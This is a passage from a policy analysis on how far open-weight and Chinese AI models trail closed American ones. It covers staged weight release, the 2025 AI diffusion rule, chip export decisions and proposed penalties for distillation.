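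CAISI's eight-month figure compares Chinese models with American ones, so it is not quite the runway that NTIA described. The British AISI came closer when it compared open-weight with closed models on one dangerous capability and explained the result as time for defenders to prepare. Both bodies report scores and lags, but to use them as NTIA intended, a government would also have to decide which score is too high and how to respond.

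### Releasing weights later or in stages

A developer can also publish weights after a delay, or give them to a few people first. NTIA listed this staged release among the measures a government could require. It is meant to let researchers study a model and find problems before more people get access. NTIA noted that serious research of this kind takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

Even Meta, one of the strongest advocates of open weights, had limited some releases. It published a demonstration and a research paper for AudioBox, but shared the model itself with only a small group of researchers because people could misuse it to imitate someone's voice. It also withheld a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. Meta did not need to know how far open models trailed closed ones in either case, because it was judging a specific kind of misuse.

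Meta also gave Llama to researchers first, and used their feedback before releasing later versions more widely. But someone with access leaked the first Llama's weights, and they were on the public internet within about a week of the model's release in February 2023. Giving weights to hundreds of researchers delays their spread only as long as every researcher keeps them private. Limited access is easier to enforce when the model stays on the developer's own servers, because users never receive a copy.

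In a recent example of a delay, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and said the weights would follow about two weeks later. If Z.ai could have published them on the day of the announcement, the wait lengthened the time between Mythos Preview and the release of the weights by about a tenth, to just under five months. Two weeks is enough to check a model for obvious problems or install an urgent update, but not for the longer research NTIA had in mind. Software companies that had not already begun looking for flaws could have done little in that time.

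A government could tie the delay to the lag. Among the comments to NTIA, the closest proposal came from Withers, who suggested encouraging the spread of American models that were near or slightly ahead of Chinese ones and discouraging the spread of the most advanced. His proposal concerned the lag between the two countries, not the lag between open and closed models. It aimed to keep foreign developers reliant on American models without giving them the best American capabilities.

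In 2024 the proposal implied some restraint, because Withers thought the United States was clearly ahead. By December 2026 the same rule would have supported more open release than American companies were offering. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were already public, and the best American open-weight model was almost three months further behind the frontier. An American company could have released a model considerably better than Ergo that was still only level with the Chinese one.

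Suppose instead that a government allowed developers to publish weights only six months (183 days) after closed models had reached the same capability. Such a rule would be hard to apply. Kimi K2.6, for example, had a lag at release of 74, 153, 195 or 256 days, depending on the counting convention. Under the first two counts, Moonshot would have had to wait another 109 or 30 days, while under the other two it could have published immediately. A different choice of benchmarks could change the result even more.

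The law would therefore have to specify the test, the counting rule and who does the measuring. It should probably use a test of the dangerous capability, because a general index could hold back a harmless model for being good at mathematics. If the purpose is to give defenders time, the six months should begin when they can first use the closed model, which may be later than its announcement. The wait would lose most of its value once another developer, perhaps in a country without the rule, published an equally capable model.

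## Policy on exporting chips and model weights

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the first American export controls on AI model weights, along with worldwide limits on advanced chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses sensitive exports, set out both in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), commonly called the AI diffusion rule. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

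### What the AI diffusion rule controlled

The rule covered only closed weights. A company needed a licence to send them abroad if the developer had used at least 10²⁶ operations to train the model, including any later fine-tuning. That is about 2.6 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Companies based in 18 allied countries could receive the weights without a licence if they met security conditions, and BIS meant to refuse most other applications. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the rule also covered weights produced abroad if the developer had trained the model on chips subject to American export law. BIS said it did not think any existing model met the conditions yet.

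The rule exempted published weights, however large the model. American export law generally doesn't cover technology anyone can obtain, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stated that the rule did not "in any way inhibit" the publication of open weights. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025) attributes the exemption to the government's current view of the risks and benefits of open models. NTIA had reached a similar view six months earlier.

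The rule's chip controls also applied worldwide. BIS kept its policy of refusing most sales to China and gave most other countries an allowance for 2025 to 2027 equal to about 50,000 of the best chips then available. A country could double its allowance by reaching an agreement with the US government.

### A threshold tied to open-weight models

The rule's threshold depended on the largest open-weight model. If P(t) is the number of operations used to train the largest published model on date t, BIS controlled closed models above

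T(t) = max(10²⁶, P(t)).

This provision reflects marginal risk: there is little point in restricting a closed model that is weaker than one anybody can download. The provision had no effect in January 2025 because no known open-weight model had reached 10²⁶ training operations. A later open-weight release from any country could have raised the threshold. If a Chinese company had published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, American companies could have exported any closed model trained with fewer operations without a licence.

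BIS therefore compared open and closed models by training compute rather than by capability. Epoch AI's compute estimates, though speculative for the closed models, show how differently the two measures can rank models. If the rule had still been in force in January 2026, xAI would have needed a licence to export the weights of Grok 4, while anyone could download Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher. OpenAI could have exported GPT-5, which scored higher than either, because its training compute was below the threshold. Open-weight models were approaching the frontier in scores without changing the threshold.

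Lawyers disagreed about how much further training a company could do on published weights before the control applied to the resulting closed model. WilmerHale put the limit at 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher, while ArentFox Schiff put it at 2.5 × 10²⁵ or 25%. The disagreement made no practical difference at the time, because a company starting from Llama 3.1 405B would have needed another 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations to reach 10²⁶, which is over either limit.

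The rule seems to have relied on the general view that closed models are ahead of open-weight ones, rather than on a measurement of the lag. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) says only that closed models have historically been more advanced. None of the four law firms' summaries gives the lag in months.

BIS also left open distillation, the route that American officials complained about most in 2026. Its guidelines for approved data centres (BIS, 2025) let operators sell access to AI models through a programming interface, and customers can collect the models' answers and use them to train their own. The guidelines set stricter conditions for any interface through which someone could extract the weights themselves within six months. BIS gives no reason in the guidelines for choosing six months. Given the lags measured in 2026,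 a comparable open-weight model might have been available to download before a slower extraction finished.

The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion rule on 13 May 2025, two days before most of its requirements would have applied. BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and said that a formal rescission and a replacement would follow, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Commerce Department objected to the rule's burden on American companies and its treatment of partner countries, neither of which concerns the lag between open and closed models. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* warned that new guidance issued at the same time could still make some AI-related transactions subject to licensing.

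### How DeepSeek R1 made the lag an argument about chips

BIS had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules several times. DeepSeek released R1 a week after BIS issued the diffusion rule. R1 passed several test thresholds 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview, and Epoch AI described it as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. American share prices briefly fell. The four-month lag made the controls look like a failure if they were meant to keep Chinese developers well behind.

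Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed in an essay published that month. He thought that DeepSeek's V3, the model underlying R1, performed nearly as well as American models seven to ten months older, and that its low cost roughly matched the general fall in training costs. He wanted stricter export controls.

R1 was a poor test of the controls then in force. DeepSeek reported training V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules and could sell in China until BIS restricted it in October 2023. R1 was therefore evidence of what a very good team could do with chips that had been legal to buy, and it was too early to tell what would happen once those chips were out of date.

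### What people said the American lead was

The most common estimate of the American lead over China is Epoch AI's, which has averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier of Epoch's index in that period came from the United States. The extremes roughly match two gaps described earlier, the 14 months between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 and the four months between o1-preview and R1. If these are the same gaps, the lead was already at its shortest when the alarm over R1 began.

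This figure is better for chip controls than Epoch AI's four-month lag between open-weight and closed models, because the controls apply to China whether or not Chinese developers publish their weights. But the figure is an average over several years, and people have used it as if it described the latest model.

*DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) presents responses to V4's release that April from three fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Chris McGuire quoted DeepSeek's statement that V4 trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". He called this broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months, although seven is outside DeepSeek's range, and concluded that export controls were working. Jessica Brandt also put the lead at about seven months, but concentrated on distillation. Michael Horowitz gave no number and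 thought the gap was the wrong thing to focus on.

DeepSeek's statement makes its disagreement with CAISI look smaller. CAISI contrasted its own estimate of an eight-month lag with one of two months, a figure that was inferred from DeepSeek's benchmark results and that DeepSeek had not claimed. McGuire says that DeepSeek's paper compared V4's reasoning and its work as an agent with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were then between four and a half and just over five months old. DeepSeek's and the American government's descriptions of the lag therefore differed by about three months.

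The figures in the table are all for China's distance from the United States.

| Date | Who | Lead | Where the figure came from | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Amodei, Anthropic | 7 to 10 months, for V3 | His own comparison with older models | Stricter chip controls |
| June 2025 | David Sacks, White House adviser on AI | Perhaps 3 to 6 months | No measurement cited | Lighter rules and wider sales of American technology |
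| April 2026 | DeepSeek | 3 to 6 months, for V4 | Its own technical report | No policy proposal |
| April 2026 | McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations | About 7 months | Earlier estimates | Tighter controls on chips, models and chipmaking tools |
| April 2026 | Brandt, Council on Foreign Relations | About 7 months | Earlier estimates | Penalties for distillation |
| May 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months | Its own tests | No policy proposal |

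Of the sources here, only Epoch AI and CAISI measured the lead with a set of tests and described their method. McGuire and Brandt relied on other people's measurements. Sacks only asserted a lead, and the White House later explained that he was referring to AI models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. Amodei and Sacks gave quite different estimates, but their policies didn't follow from those estimates. Someone who thinks the lead is three months could support tighter controls to protect it, or could oppose them because such a small lead isn't worth the lost sales.

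By July 2026, CAISI's eight-month estimate had become the standard for judging new Chinese models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited it, reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months, and suggested that Kimi K3 had wiped out much of that lead. The headline claimed much more than the test results could support. Part of Axios' evidence was that people comparing answers on Arena ranked Kimi K3 above Claude Opus 4.8, a more expensive model that scaling01 notes was only seven weeks older. But preference rankings are the kind of test most favourable to Kimi K3, and its lag on Epoch AI's index was near the low end of the range since 2023, not below it.

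### Whether the controls caused the lag

The effect of chip controls on the lag is the difference between the lag with them and the lag that would have existed without them, but only the lag with them can be observed. A four-month lag could mean that the controls failed, or that they stopped Chinese developers from catching up. An eight-month lag could be a result of the controls, or American companies might have led by that much anyway because they had more money and started earlier.

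The earlier formula for converting a compute advantage into a lag gives an idea of how uncertain the effect of the controls is. Suppose they halved Chinese developers' compute, and the lag is now seven months. If the compute required for a given result falls fourteenfold a year, the lag would have been about four months without the controls. If it falls threefold a year, there would have been no lag. So even an exact count of the chips kept out of China would not be enough to estimate with any confidence how many months the controls added to the lag.

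Export controls don't limit Amazon's purchases of Nvidia chips, yet its Ergo trailed the frontier by almost three months more than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Access to chips is evidently not enough to keep a developer close to the frontier. But the comparison is rough. Amazon may have put less effort into open-weight models than Moonshot did, and the comparison doesn't show how much better Moonshot would do with Amazon's chips.

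Smuggling weakens the test further. According to McGuire, American officials said that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow in China. In its paper on V3, DeepSeek disclosed which chips it had used, but in its report on V4 it did not. If the officials are right, V4's lag shows the effect of controls that companies can evade. Opponents of controls can fairly point out that the United States has so far managed no other kind. Supporters can reply that a company would hardly bother to smuggle chips if it could do as well without them.

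If the lag grew as Chinese developers' older chips went out of date, that would be better evidence that controls were working. Through July 2026, it had not clearly grown. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months for V4 to six for GLM-5.2, though on a changed set of tests. McGuire thought the gap might be widening because American companies were using AI to develop their next models faster. That could happen, but it would result from better models as well as more chips, so controls would not be the only cause.

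McGuire also claimed that closing the loopholes would let the United States build a lead "measured in years, not months". By the same formula, this looks difficult. For a two-year lead, American developers would need about 200 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals if the compute required for a given capability falls fourteenfold a year, or nine times as much if it falls threefold. The slower rate doesn't fit the record very well, because some American companies already have a tenfold advantage, which at that rate should have given them a lead of about two years. His proposal would therefore have to work largely by slowing the spread of methods and model outputs. He does want to restrict access to American models, but Chinese developers also learn from published research and from one another.

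Such a lead also could not appear quickly. The time lag grows by at most one day per day, so going from seven months to 24 would take at least 17 months even if Chinese progress stopped. New controls could take longer, since Chinese companies would keep training models with the chips they already had.

### Matching a model and having the chips to run it

A developer trains a model once, but needs chips every time someone uses it. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had too few chips to serve V4 Pro to most customers. McGuire therefore thought the model's low price hardly mattered. A measured lag doesn't reflect this shortage, because testers only need to run the model on their own questions.

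Chip controls might thus do more to limit how widely Chinese companies can offer their models than to keep those models behind. That limit reduces what the companies can earn from their services. It also affects their research, since a company with spare chips can run many more copies of its best model to assist its engineers.

Publishing the weights partly makes up for DeepSeek's shortage of chips. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented Nvidia H200 and B200 chips, and any company outside China with similar chips can do the same. The shortage therefore limits customers who depend on DeepSeek's own service much more than it limits a hospital in Brazil or a hosting company in Texas that runs the model itself. Horowitz thought countries would gain power by adopting AI quickly, and that many users would choose a cheap, open model that was good enough. By his reasoning, the United States could lose much of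 the market even if it kept a seven-month lead. Chinese models already had more downloads than American ones on Hugging Face.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, however. Someone who runs a downloaded Chinese model on Nvidia chips is still buying American hardware. Chip controls can't prevent this use, but they give the United States some influence over where it happens.

A common argument against controls is that they push China to build its own industry. DeepSeek optimised V4 to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, reportedly at the Chinese government's direction. But running a finished model is easier than training one. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that Chinese chips are catching up in specifications, but that American controls on chipmaking equipment make them more expensive to produce at scale, and their software is unstable and badly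 documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, though they can use domestic ones at a higher cost. The officials' account that V4 was trained on Nvidia chips and then adapted to Huawei's would fit that forecast.

### What a few months are worth

The same lag can mean a larger difference in ability when progress is faster. scaling01 defends the importance of the American lead by noting that the length of software task AI can complete doubles about every four months. If the leader is L months ahead and the doubling time is D months, the leader's models can complete tasks longer by a factor of

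2^(L/D).

If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a seven-month lead means tasks 3.4 times as long, compared with twice as long if it doubles every seven months. If a Chinese model could complete ten-hour tasks, the best American one could complete 34-hour tasks in the first case and 20-hour tasks in the second. A government that saw the lead stay at seven months might wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

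The value of that difference depends on how the leading country uses it. Seven months may be enough to find and repair flaws in important software, but it is probably not enough for an army or a health service to buy a system, test it and train its staff. Competitors will often match the better model before these slower users put it to work, so for them Horowitz's emphasis on adoption makes more sense than McGuire's on the frontier. The lead matters most to AI companies, which can use a new model in their research as soon as it is ready. If models speed up that research considerably, a short lead could grow into a long one, but the lags measured through 2026 don't yet show this.

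### The decisions on H20 and H200 chips

The Trump administration changed its limits on chip exports to China several times. In April 2025 it required a licence to export the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China after the October 2023 rules. In July it agreed to let sales resume, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. On 8 December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200, with 25% going to the government. BIS began considering those sales case by case in January 2026.

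Allowing exports of the H200 was a much larger concession than allowing exports of the H20. The strictest chip controls begin at a processing performance of 4,800, according to ArentFox Schiff. Processing performance combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The H20 scores about 2,400 and the H200 about 15,800. The newer Blackwell chips were still barred in April 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

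Lutnick and Trump defended the sales by comparing the chips with better ones that China would not get. Neither cited a measured lag between models. If the sales doubled a Chinese developer's compute, the formula above would predict a lag about three months shorter at the faster rate of improvement, once the developer had installed the chips and trained a model on them. The effect also depends on Chinese policy, which can itself contribute to a shortage of chips. In August 2025 the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20.

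Members of Congress tried to take some of these decisions away from the administration. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location, to combat smuggling. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their products to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate included that act in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but the final version in December left it out. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip sales to China roughly as it can block arms sales. None of the three bills made the controls depend on how far Chinese models trailed.

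Some analysts wanted to change the purpose of the controls as well as their strictness. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) recommended recalibrating the controls, giving more support to American open models and encouraging companies to use permissive licences. Their concern was the influence China gains when other countries adopt its technology. A lag between the best models is a poor measure of that influence, for the reasons Horowitz gave.

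### Measures against distillation

On 23 April 2026, the day before DeepSeek released V4, the White House formally accused Chinese organisations of large-scale campaigns to extract capabilities from American models and said it would explore ways to hold them accountable. The State Department instructed its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

Brandt considered these steps a start, but thought companies caught distilling American models still faced few consequences. She suggested financial sanctions and placing the companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that face trade restrictions. A listing would also warn cloud providers and chip sellers that doing business with the company was risky. She also wanted the government to share intelligence with American developers and make it easier for them to work together. Most of these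 measures would apply after the distillation had happened, so they could discourage a company from trying again but would not remove what an existing model had learned.

Arguments for penalties have sometimes used the evidence carelessly. Horowitz wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of using over 24,000 fake accounts for more than 16 million interactions. Those are Anthropic's totals for three companies, and DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the interactions. McGuire credited distillation with saving DeepSeek hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, which is hard to believe if that 1% was most of what DeepSeek collected. DeepSeek may have collected more without being noticed, but the published figures don't show it.

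After the White House accused Moonshot in July of distilling Fable, SiliconANGLE reported that there was no evidence that Kimi K3 had been trained on Anthropic's more restricted Mythos. It also reported that Anthropic wanted three things from the government: controls on powerful chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Only the tests would deal directly with a dangerous model, since the other two measures can at best delay it.

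Penalties could prompt the countermeasures that China threatened in September, and they would also make it harder to infer the effect of chip exports from the lag. If the United States blocked distillation while selling China more H200s, the first policy would tend to widen the lag and the second to narrow it. An unchanged lag could then mean either that the two effects had offset each other or that neither policy had any effect.
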